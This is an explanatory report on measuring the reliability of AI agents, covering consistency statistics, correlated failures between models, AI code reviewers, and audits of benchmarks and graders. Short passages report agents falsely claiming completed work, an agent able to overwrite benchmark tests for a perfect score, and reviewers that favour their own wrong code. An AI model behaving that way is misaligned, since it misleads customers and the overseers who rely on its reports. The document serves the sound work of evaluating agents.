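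Overall reliability improved slightly over those two years, with a moderate gain on the customer-service tasks and almost none on GAIA. Agents chose similar kinds of actions from run to run but took them in different orders, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents coped well when the researchers made tools fail at random or renamed the fields in a tool's output. They had more trouble when GPT-4o reworded their instructions without changing the meaning, although the newest models did somewhat better. Calibration also improved in recent models. Discrimination improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse, so a deployer still cannot rely on low confidence to identify failures. Safety violations became rarer, and the most common kind was a wrong charge or refund.

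The measure of outcome consistency affects how much to read into the slow progress. If $\hat p$ is the share of successful runs on a task, the task scores

$$(2\hat p - 1)^2,$$

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails, because the researchers wanted to separate reliability from ability. As a result, a model that used to fail a task every time and now solves it half the time has become more capable and less consistent. Some of the gap between progress in accuracy and progress in reliability is therefore a consequence of the definition. For a deployer who wants correct results every time, pass^k is the more relevant measure.

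Five runs also make agents look more consistent than they are. An agent that succeeds half the time should score 0, but its expected score from five runs is 0.2, because five runs cannot split evenly and are sometimes lopsided by chance. In general, $K$ runs add $4p(1-p)/K$ to the expected score of a task with true success rate $p$. When $p$ is 80%, the expected score from five runs is 0.49, while the true value is 0.36.

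The robustness scores can also hide changes, because they compare averages. If rewording makes an agent fail five tasks it used to solve and solve five it used to fail, its score is still a perfect 1. With only 26 customer-service tasks, the standard error of an average can reach 10 percentage points, so small differences between models on that set mean little. The study used one software set-up per benchmark, and its newest models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) already have successors.

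### Random variation and unclear instructions

A deployer cannot tell from a low pass^k what to fix. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the causes of a low score on OSWorld, a set of tasks in which an agent operates a desktop computer. One agent, built on GPT-5, solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs but only about 36% in all ten. It solved about 42% of the tasks in some runs but not in others.

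The researchers first removed randomness from the models' output by using temperature zero and batch-invariant computation. Among three smaller models, pass^3 rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a Qwen model. Making each agent reuse the same high-level plan did not reliably help either. All three still succeeded on some runs and failed on others, since a desktop can respond differently even when the model's computation is fixed.

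Clearer instructions helped more consistently. The researchers used the grading script to rewrite the tasks with explicit conditions for success. In other tests, they made cosmetic changes to the computer's environment or let the agent retry a failed task up to five times. The table shows pass^3 for the three stronger models.

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
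| Original task | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Cosmetic changes to the environment | 41.6% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
| Explicit conditions for success | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Retries without specific feedback | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
| Retries with specific feedback | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

GPT-5 and Claude did slightly better in one attempt with explicit conditions than with up to five retries without specific feedback. This is some of the best evidence that declaring the success criterion in advance makes an agent more dependable, if the agent can read it. The rewriters knew exactly what the grading script would check. A deployer who writes its own contract has the same advantage, but a customer who types a request does not. The feedback results are harder to apply to other settings because the feedback came from a simulated user with access to the grader's signals.

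To compare two conditions, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran the same tasks under both and counted the tasks that changed. Let $b$ be the number of tasks that the agent solved every time only under the new condition, and $c$ the number that it solved every time only under the old one. McNemar's test computes

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

and treats a value above 3.84 as significant at the usual 5% level. If 30 tasks improve and 10 get worse, the value is 10, which is strong evidence of a real improvement. If 130 improve and 110 get worse, the net gain is again 20 tasks, but the value is only 1.7, and chance could easily explain it. A shop can use the same test when it changes models, by giving both versions the same set of old requests. It should also read the cases that got worse, since a new version with a better average may fail customers whom the old one served correctly.

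### Easy questions, asked again and reworded

Agents take many steps, so their inconsistency could come from the length of the work. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) removes that factor by asking models simple questions that need a single answer and no tools, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 544 questions in 136 families, each containing four versions of one problem with different names, order or layout. Each of 18 current models answered every question six times.

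The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer all four versions correctly in four runs each, 16 answers in total, the average for these five fell to 85.8%. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Small differences between models grew under the stricter rule. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind when all 16 answers had to be right.

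Repetition accounts for little of the drop in the best models' scores. The top five models average 95.5% when they only have to answer the same question correctly four times, about one point below their single-try score. Nearly all of the remaining drop occurs when they also have to answer the other three versions correctly.

These figures show why multiplying an average is a poor way to estimate repeated success. The top five averaged 96.9% on a single try, which would give a 60% chance of 16 correct answers in a row if the answers were independent. The real figure is much higher because the failures cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong in all six runs, and the other half from questions it got right on some runs and wrong on others. In one family of questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models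 failed the same version, which accounted for 78 of the family's 89 wrong answers. A tester who ran only one of the other three versions, even a hundred times, would probably have concluded that the models could solve the problem.

More reasoning before each answer raised consistency, but unevenly. Gemini 4 Carbon's score under the 16-answer rule rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on questions about arithmetic and rule-following, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on questions about reading images.

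The failure rates do not describe everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but that figure can't be compared with the failure rates under the strict rule, because each person tried a question once and nobody tested people on the reworded versions. The pattern of failures is still useful to a deployer, since it shows that ten runs each of ten differently worded refund requests will reveal more than a hundred runs of a single wording.

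### Requests and versions that the tests did not cover

All the calculations in this section assume that the test runs resemble future runs. A random sample of old requests will contain few rare ones. If one request in a thousand concerns a recalled product, a sample of 59 has only a 6% chance of including any. The shop has to add such cases deliberately, and it should report their results separately, because a sample weighted towards rare cases no longer represents ordinary traffic.

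Customers also differ in how they behave in conversation. *AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested a customer-support agent with simulated users of different personalities. On one task, the agent succeeded every time with some personalities and half the time with others. The whole experiment had only 19 conversations, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Still, the result illustrates how a tester who always simulates a polite, patient customer could collect 59 runs without a failure and learn nothing about how the agent handles other customers.

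A test result also applies only to the system that was tested. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft from the industry group MLCommons and several partners, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose reporting results in a profile that states how independently the agent works, in what setting, which actions it may and may not take, and which controls surround it. The profile has an expiry date and lists the changes that cancel it or require new tests. Removing a critical control usually cancels the profile, as does giving the agent a more consequential kind of action or replacing the model when this can alter the behaviour tested. If the agent fails even one safety requirement, the deployer cannot issue a profile, however good the average performance is.

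The proposal has no results from use yet, but its reasoning follows from the statistics. If the refund agent's supplier replaces the model the day after the test, the 59 successes came from an agent that no longer serves customers. At the contract's limit of one dollar per run, repeating the test costs the shop at most 59 dollars in computing. Showing a 99.9% success rate would cost up to 2,995 dollars each time, and the shop would also have to decide whether each of the 2,995 results was correct.

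## Reliability when agents are chained or check one another

Checking thousands of results by hand is slow, so some deployers have a second agent review the first one's work. Others split a task into stages and give each stage to a different agent. In both cases, someone has to estimate the reliability of the whole system, usually by multiplying the reliability figures for each agent.

If four agents work in sequence and each succeeds on 75% of tasks, multiplying gives a success rate of $0.75^4 \approx 31.6\%$ for the whole chain. If the refund agent decides 5% of requests wrongly and a reviewing agent misses 10% of wrong decisions, multiplying suggests that only 0.5% of requests end in an unnoticed error.

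Both calculations assume that the agents fail independently, meaning that one agent's failure does not change the probability that the other will fail. Bhardwaj's original contract framework needs this assumption to combine two agents' contracts, but Bhardwaj did not test it. The assumption is hard to believe when the reviewer runs on the same model as the writer. If a model reads the delivery date "4/3" as 4 March when deciding a refund, a second copy will probably read it the same way when checking the decision.

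Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the success rates of two agents, and let $c$ be the covariance of their successes, which is positive when they tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Then

$$\Pr(\text{both succeed}) = p_A\,p_B + c, \qquad \Pr(\text{both fail}) = (1-p_A)(1-p_B) + c.$$

When $c$ is positive, the multiplied figure underestimates the reliability of a chain, where both agents have to succeed, and overestimates the protection from a reviewer or a backup, which is there to prevent both from failing.

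### Two copies of one model

Bhardwaj and colleagues measured the size of this effect on 18,000 constructed tasks, which they call missions. They committed their hypotheses, sample sizes and main statistic to their code repository before collecting the results. In each mission, one agent handed its work to another. The missions were retail and finance tasks, such as applying a refund policy or screening a transaction against a watchlist. Ordinary code, rather than a language model, checked whether each agent had kept the hard rules of its contract. The first agent always ran on Mistral Small, while the second agent's model differed across three groups of 6,000 missions.

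| Second agent | Its failure rate | Both fail, if independent | Both failed | Share of missions with any failure on which both failed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 37.2% | 14.6% | 36.3% | 90.0% | 784 |
| Different model, same vendor | 50.8% | 19.9% | 38.2% | 73.6% | 131 |
| Different model, different vendor | 36.9% | 14.0% | 33.1% | 79.4% | 107 |

The odds ratio is the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed, divided by the odds that it fails when the first has succeeded. If the agents fail independently, the ratio is 1.

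Measured by the odds ratio, replacing one Mistral Small agent with either its sibling or a model from a different vendor significantly reduced the association between the two agents' failures. Changing the vendor as well as the model did not reduce it significantly further. The share of overlapping failures was higher for the other vendor's model than for the sibling, but the sibling is a weaker model that failed alone on 757 missions. Such failures lower the share whether or not the two agents' failures are associated, a defect the odds ratio does not have. Two smaller experiments with other layouts confirmed the benefit of a different model but gave no consistent result for vendors, although the odds ratio fell somewhat in one of them. The researchers disclose that they chose the odds ratio for this comparison after seeing the data.

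In a handoff, bad work from the first agent can also spoil the second agent's input, so both can fail even without shared blind spots. This can't fully explain the joint failures, because they also occurred in the other two layouts, where agents never saw each other's output. In one of these, two copies of Mistral Small working separately both failed on 83 to 85% of the missions on which either failed. Some of the overlap may still come from the tasks. Answers were limited to 160 tokens, and the same people wrote the contracts and the scoring code, so any pair of agents would have failed a mission that needed a longer answer or had a faulty rule.

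Because of the association, the chain did better than multiplying the two success rates would predict. Both copies succeeded on 59.7% of missions, compared with a predicted 38.1%. The preregistration described this outcome as evidence that multiplication overstates reliability, but the researchers' own proof shows that multiplication understates the reliability of a chain. A deployer can avoid this error by measuring the second agent only on missions that the first got right. Mistral Small passed 60.6% of missions as the first agent, and the second copy passed 98.6% of those. Multiplying these two rates gives the correct 59.7%.

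### A guaranteed floor

Without any knowledge of how failures overlap, the success rates of the parts guarantee very little. Take the four agents that each succeed on 75 of 100 tasks. If all four fail on the same 25 tasks, the chain succeeds on 75. If each fails on a different 25, every task fails somewhere and the chain never succeeds. In general, the guaranteed floor for $m$ agents is

$$\max\big(0,\; p_1 + \dots + p_m - (m-1)\big).$$

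The floor is much more useful when the agents are reliable. A chain of four agents that are each 95% reliable has a floor of 80%, compared with 81.5% if the agents are independent, so a deployer loses little by not assuming independence.

For less reliable agents, records of which ones succeed together can raise the floor on how often all of them succeed. Suppose three agents each pass 60% of missions, and every pair passes 46.5% together. The individual rates alone give a floor of zero. But the missions the first agent passes with the second, and those it passes with the third, each make up 46.5% of the total and all fall within the 60% that the first agent passes. The two groups must therefore overlap by at least 46.5 + 46.5 − 60 = 33 points, so all three agents pass together on at least 33% of missions.

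Bhardwaj and colleagues automate this reasoning:

1. Run the agents on the same missions and record how often each one passes, how often each pair passes together and, if possible, how often each group of three does.
2. List every pattern of passes and failures. Four agents have 16 patterns, each with an unknown probability.
3. Turn each measurement into a constraint. For example, the probabilities of the four patterns in which agents 1 and 2 both pass must add up to the measured rate for that pair, within a margin for sampling error.
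4. Use a linear program, a standard method for finding the smallest value of a sum under such constraints, to search all the sets of probabilities that fit. The result is the lowest possible chance that all four agents pass.

The margins are wide enough that, with 95% confidence, the search includes the true probabilities. If it does, the true reliability is at least the floor, whatever the pattern of dependence.

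In a separate set of 717 missions with four copies of one model, all four passed in 53.3% of missions. Using the records of single agents and pairs, the linear program gave a lower bound of 24.55% for this rate. Adding the records of groups of three raised the bound to 41.16%. Most of the remaining gap comes from sampling error, because treating the measured rates as exact would have narrowed the range to between 52.7% and 53.4%.

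A deployer who can run all four agents on the same missions does not need the linear program. They can count the missions that all four passed and apply the standard interval for a single success rate, which gives a lower bound of about 50% on these data. The linear program is useful when different groups of agents have worked together but the full chain has never run. It suits only small chains, because the number of patterns doubles with every added agent.

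Another common approach is to model the dependence between the agents' failures. Reliability engineers usually use the one-factor Gaussian copula, which assumes that one hidden influence, such as the difficulty of the task, makes agents fail together. Fitted to the three agents above, it estimates that all three pass 39.2% of missions. However, the same individual and pair rates are also compatible with a true figure of 33.0%, so they cannot be used to tell which is right.

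Collecting more data makes this error more dangerous, because the confidence interval shrinks around 39.2% and its lower end becomes more likely to lie above the true value. Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated a case in which the true value was 33.0%. The fitted model's lower limit was valid in 36% of trials with 250 missions and in 1% of trials with 2,000. The linear program's floor was valid in every trial. The researchers built this case to be as unfavourable as the measurements allowed, so it shows that the failure can happen but does not show that it is common.

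### How far the result reaches

The 90.0% figure comes from one small model on tasks that it failed more than a third of the time. In a further test, Grok 4.5 took the first step and failed only 1.7% of 1,901 missions. Both agents failed in 33 of the 113 missions (29%) where at least one failed. Their failures were still strongly associated, since the second agent failed every mission that Grok failed.

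The main experiment used only one substitute model from the same vendor and one from another, which is too few to support a rule about choosing vendors. The substitutes differed from Mistral Small in ability as well as training. The researchers were testing their own framework, and the lead author's company develops the software that issues the certificates. The preregistration and automatic scoring reduce the concern about bias, but outsiders have not repeated the work.

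Other measurements from 2026 also find that different models fail together. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten coding agents 280 chains of 20 programming requests, each building on the code left by the one before. On the first attempt, 16% of the chains defeated all ten agents and another 16% defeated none, where independent failures would have produced fewer than one such chain. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, and a standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

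$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2.$$

*The End of Code Review* (2026) proposes replacing human code review with several reviewing agents that must all agree, but concedes that a writer and a reviewer from the same model family may share blind spots. Kohli's results suggest being cautious about agreement even across families. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same ability would have been right more than 99.9% of the time when they all agreed.

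Mixing model families may help less than the resulting fall in error correlation suggests. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had pairs of open models judge true and false claims, and read the verdicts from the models' internal activations. With one method of reading the activations, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. If two checkers miss 10% and 5% of errors, the share that both miss is 0.5% if their misses are independent, about 2.1% if the misses have a correlation of 0.25, and 5% in the worst case. Making either checker more accurate can therefore help as much as making the pair more diverse.

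### Agents as reviewers

The agents behind the joint-failure figures above did not review one another's work. In a separate experiment, Cuadron and Gupta had their ten models review correct and incorrect code written by all ten. The reviewers could write and run their own tests. Seven of them accepted between 77% and 95% of the incorrect code. The other three, all from OpenAI, caught more of the incorrect code but also rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct code.

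Those three reviewers were much more lenient with their own work. Each accepted 68 to 82% of its own wrong code, compared with 37 to 52% of the other models' wrong code. But they also rejected far more of the other models' correct code, so they were stricter with other models' code without being much better at telling good from bad. This weakens the case for using a different model as the reviewer.

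Reviewers can do better on easier material. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), a coding agent reviewed short programs and accepted none of the 157 faulty ones, but rejected 18.2% of the correct ones.

Which model reviews the code can also matter more than whether it differs from the model that wrote it. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a reviewer could rewrite solutions to 116 programming problems without running the code.

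| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 improved its own drafts but made Claude's worse. Song Tae-Eun (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, also found it hard to separate the effect of diversity from that of ability. Together, one review by the writer's own model and one by a stronger outside model found 56.7% of 150 planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the writer's model. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the outside model, so the improvement may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

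### What a deployer can claim for an AI reviewer

For the refund shop, the rate of unnoticed errors is always

$$\Pr(\text{agent wrong}) \times \Pr(\text{reviewer accepts} \mid \text{agent wrong}).$$

This formula does not require independence, but the shop has to measure the second factor on the refund agent's own mistakes. A reviewer may score much better on planted errors or on other agents' mistakes.

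Suppose the shop runs both agents on 1,000 old requests for which it knows the right decision. The refund agent gets 50 wrong, and the reviewer rejects 20 of those and 40 of the 950 correct decisions. Thirty wrong decisions get through, which is 3% of all requests and six times the 0.5% from the opening calculation. A person also has to look at the 60 rejected decisions, most of which were correct. The reviewer's catch rate is still uncertain after this test, because catching 20 out of 50 is consistent with a rate anywhere from about 26% to 55%.

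The shop may claim that, on requests like these, the reviewer caught 20 of the agent's 50 errors and 3% of decisions were still wrong after review. It may not claim an error rate of 0.5% based on separate tests, or call the reviewer independent just because another company made it. It also may not present the two agents' agreement on a refund as proof that the refund is correct.

Checks that bring in outside information can catch mistakes that a second opinion would miss. When a request failed hidden tests based on the original developers' work, Cuadron and Gupta told the coding agents only that verification had failed and gave them one chance to repair the code. The share of chains completed rose from 51% to 59%. The shop's nearest equivalent is the refund contract's program, which checks each payment against the trace and the ledger. It would catch a wrong amount even if both agents had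 made the same mistake, but if the order record is wrong, it will approve the wrong amount.

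## Audits of the tests and graders that declare success

Any measured success rate is calculated from a grader's verdicts, and a grader can accept a bad output (a false pass) or reject a good one (a false fail). More runs do not help if the grader repeats its mistake on each of them. For example, a program that checks refunds against a faulty order record will pass the wrong amount every time.

Most of the evidence about graders comes from benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks developers use to compare agents. A team that tests its own agent has to choose among the same kinds of grader.

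### How graders make mistakes

The simplest grader is a program that looks for a piece of text. Suppose a task asks for the capital of France, and the program passes any answer that contains "Paris". It will accept "The capital of France is not Paris" and an answer that lists every large French city. A program that requires the whole answer to equal "Paris" avoids both mistakes but rejects "It's Paris". Tests of code have the same problem. A test that leaves out an unusual input passes code that fails only on that input, and a test that expects a particular function name fails correct code that uses another name.

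Other graders compare the final state of a database or set of files with the state a correct run should produce, and ignore what the agent writes. For the 38-dollar kettle, the ledger should show one payment of 38 dollars. This comparison passes an agent that paid before it checked the customer's identity, because the ledger is the same either way. It also misses damage outside the ledger, such as a changed delivery address. If a task has several acceptable results but its author thought of only one, the comparison fails the others.

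A language model with a written rubric can recognise "It's Paris" as correct and judge whether a message is courteous. But it can also accept a confident wrong answer, and it may give different verdicts on the same output.

Experts understand the work best, but they are slow and do not always agree. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR asked four maintainers, who decide which changes enter a software project, to review 296 changes written by AI. To measure the noise in these decisions, METR also had maintainers review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and they approved only 68% of them.

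### What the mistakes do to a score

Let $g$ be the share of outputs that are truly good, $a$ the share of bad outputs that the grader accepts, and $b$ the share of good outputs that it rejects. The measured success rate is

$$m = g(1-b) + (1-g)\,a.$$

When 60% of outputs are good, a grader that rejects 10% of the good ones and accepts 20% of the bad ones gives a measured success rate of $m = 0.54 + 0.08 = 62\%$. This is close to the true rate only because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. Of every 62 outputs the grader passes, 8 are bad, or about one in eight, and of every 38 it fails, 6 are good.

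The same grader misleads in different ways depending on how good the agent is:

| Truly good outputs | Measured success | Passes that are wrong | Failures that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 67% | 1% |
| 60% | 62% | 13% | 16% |
| 95% | 86.5% | 1% | 70% |

Grader errors account for most of a weak agent's passes and most of a strong agent's failures, so engineers who study a strong agent's failures to improve it will mostly be looking at faults in the test.

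Grading errors also make the test that requires 59 straight successes to show a 95% success rate unreliable. If the grader wrongly fails 10% of good outputs, a perfect agent would pass all 59 runs only 0.2% of the time. If the grader instead passes every good output but also 20% of bad ones, 59 straight passes support a true success rate of only 93.75%.

### Audits of benchmarks

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a checklist and applies it to ten popular agent benchmarks. Under the checklist, a task is valid if the agents that can complete it are exactly those with the ability it is meant to test, and an outcome is valid if a pass indicates success. Seven of the ten benchmarks had faults in their tasks, seven had faults in how they judged outcomes, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

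The faults differed greatly in size:

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline service | An agent that does nothing passes every impossible request | 38% for no work |
| SWE-Lancer, freelance programming | The agent can overwrite the tests | Up to 100% with no task solved |
| KernelBench, code for graphics processors | The tests vary the numbers but not the shape or memory layout of the data | 31 points too high |
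| WebArena, website tasks | The graders accept irrelevant additions and some empty replies | 1.4 to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld, tasks in the Chrome browser | Websites changed, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low for one agent |

The τ-bench fault arises from comparing final states. When a customer asks for something the airline's rules forbid, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed, the correct result is an unchanged database. An agent that returns empty messages also leaves the database unchanged. That agent scored 38%, while an agent built on GPT-4o that tried to serve the customers scored 35%. The airline set's 50 tasks also included the 24 faulty ones that Rabanser and colleagues left out of their study.

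Zhu and colleagues chose well-known benchmarks with public code, so seven in ten is not an estimate for benchmarks in general. The sizes of the individual faults are better evidence because the researchers tested them by experiment. The SWE-Lancer result shows only that an agent could get a perfect score by cheating.

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, looked for false fails by examining the complete traces, including screenshots, of 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Two language models labelled every run. Two groups of people then independently labelled 104 of them, including every run on which the models disagreed.

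| Benchmark | Failures examined | Good work rejected | Task impossible | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

Of the 150 verdicts, 23 (15.3%) were wrong, with a 95% interval from 10.4 to 22.0%. One OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery. On AssistantBench, which uses the open web, agents ran into broken search engines and tests meant to block bots. WorkArena's program, which checks particular fields in office records, made no detectable mistakes, but 24 verdicts without a detected error are consistent with an error rate of up to about 12%.

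The 15.3% depends on who did the labelling. On the 104 runs that everyone reviewed, the share of verdicts judged wrong ranged from 7.7% for one model to 20.2% for one human group. The audit also covered only failures, so it provides no evidence about false passes.

Reading traces by hand limits how much anyone can audit. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) instead used an agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 to read the instructions, tests and reference answers of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported a major fault, meaning one that makes the task unsolvable as written, in 25.7% of them. The share was 13% in mathematics (where most answers are numbers), 14% in coding, and above 40% in medicine and safety.

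An automated auditor is itself a grader, so Wang and colleagues measured its errors. People who checked 56 of its major findings fully confirmed 73% and at least partly confirmed 91%. To measure how many faults it missed, the researchers used Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks in which the maintainers had separately identified 21 faults. The auditor found 14 of them, running on an earlier model but with access to traces of real runs. False alarms raise the 25.7% figure and missed faults lower it, so it is a rough estimate.

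When Wang and colleagues removed the tasks with reported faults, average scores rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. Part of the rise could come from the auditor mistaking hard tasks for faulty ones. That part seems small on SWE-bench Verified, where reviewers fully confirmed 92% of the 25 findings they checked.

### Passing tests and acceptable work

SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software issues that Bjarnason and colleagues used, was for a time the most widely used measure of coding agents. Hidden tests determine whether an agent's change solves the problem described in the task. When OpenAI assembled the set in 2024, three engineers independently reviewed each candidate task. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the set.

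OpenAI had examined 138 tasks that its o3 model failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

- In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests were too narrow and demanded details that a correct solution did not need. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task description never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for work that the description did not request. One task described a single bug, but its tests covered three.
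- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

These percentages apply only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model kept failing them. Faulty tests are concentrated in such tasks. About 82 tasks were faulty, or 16% of the full 500. That is still large compared with the progress measured on the benchmark, where the best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

OpenAI also found that some of the answers were in models' training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not ask for, so remembering the real project's code helped a model pass. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that the project had added this parameter in about version 4.1. Zhu and colleagues also cite research by Yu and colleagues, who found that incorrect changes could pass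 the tests on 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified's tasks.

Correct code may still be unacceptable to the people who maintain it. METR's maintainers could ask for revisions because a change did not work, broke other code or was of poor quality. METR concluded that maintainers would reject many changes that pass the benchmark's tests. It reports results relative to the 68% approval rate for human work, so a model whose changes are approved 34% of the time would score 50%. This adjustment avoids penalizing the model for the reviewers' inconsistency.

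Some newer benchmarks try to build the maintainer's judgement into the grader. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes tasks that more than 20 open-source developers made from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The grading combines tests with rubrics for style, the quality of the agent's own tests and whether the change stays within the scope of the request. Cognition released version 2.0 in October 2026. In November, Anthropic reported that its Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 49.1%, the best result in its comparison. Scores on SWE-bench Verified are far higher, but its tasks are also easier, so the gap does not measure how much of the work that passes tests is unacceptable. The rubrics also need checking. Epoch AI, a research group that reviews benchmarks, gave the previous version the verdict "Not enough info" in *FrontierCode 1.1*.

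Epoch AI has also tested agents on its own work and graded the results by hand. In October 2026, six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) judged the agents' work by the standards they expect of colleagues. The two leading models met 65% of the rubric on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two models roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores.

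None of the six models met the standard for an employee on any task. An agent can therefore satisfy 82% of a rubric on average without producing one piece of work that its employer would accept. Weighted success criteria in a task contract have the same weakness. The agents tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason not to let them grade it. The tasks come from a single organisation, so the figures may not apply to other kinds of work. A refund, for example, has a much clearer standard than a research article.

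### False claims of completion

An agent usually ends its run with a message about what it did, and the message may be false. Suppose the payment service times out, but the refund agent tells the customer that $38 is on the way. To a grader that reads only the conversation, the task looks finished. Language models are poor at catching such false claims. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Advani and colleagues, who found that models acting as judges give too much weight to confident language. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, no configuration scored above 0.65.

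When an agent claims success but the benchmark's grader recorded a failure, either could be wrong. Sediqin and colleagues therefore rerun the grader on the saved output. If the output fails again, they count the claim as false. If they cannot rerun the grader, they leave the claim unconfirmed. All five agent configurations they tested made confirmed false claims, but they do not infer that the agents knew the claims were false.

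The same study examined 84 recorded passes on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks. To count as trusted, a pass had to meet four conditions:

- The benchmark's own grader passed the saved output again.
- The values in the answer came from work recorded in the trace, unless the task allowed a direct answer.
- The agent made no serious false claim about its work.
- Five repeated runs all stayed in the same band of scores (pass, partial or fail).

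Only 19 of the 84 passes (22.6%) met all four. On Terminal-Bench, 42.2% of 180 passes did, and most of the others failed because repeated runs gave different results.

Some of the remaining passes were correct, but a correct output loses its trusted status if nobody can rerun the grader or if the agent fails on another attempt. What the agent might have done on another run doesn't matter to a customer who received the right refund. The separate conditions are more useful to an auditor than the combined figure, because an invented value and an unstable result need different remedies.

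### Four ways to improve a verdict

A deployer can write stricter grading programs. Zhu and colleagues helped to repair CVE-Bench, where agents attack deliberately vulnerable websites. Its grader had counted one kind of attack as successful whenever the word SLEEP appeared in the database log, even if the command never ran, which raised the score by 32.5%. But tests can be too strict, as the narrow tests in SWE-bench Verified show. Dong and colleagues recommend checking exactly what the task statement declares and testing the checker on examples of both good and bad work.

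Two simple trials catch many faults in a grading program. The tester runs a known correct solution, which should pass, and an agent that does nothing, which should fail. The second trial would have exposed the τ-bench fault immediately. Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran both trials on their set of industrial analysis tasks in *DMAIC-Bench*. The correct solutions scored 1.000 and the agent that did nothing scored 0.000. They point out that the trials cannot detect a misunderstood rule if the tester has built the same misunderstanding into both the solution and the grader.

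Where a program cannot judge the output, a deployer can use a language model and measure how well it agrees with people. Raw agreement is misleading when most outputs pass. Two graders who each pass 90% of outputs at random will agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}.$$

If the two graders agree on 85% of outputs, kappa is only 0.17. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 reported no such statistic. He chose the papers to cover known problems, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field. For verdicts that decide whether to deploy an agent, he proposes a minimum of 0.80 on a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha.

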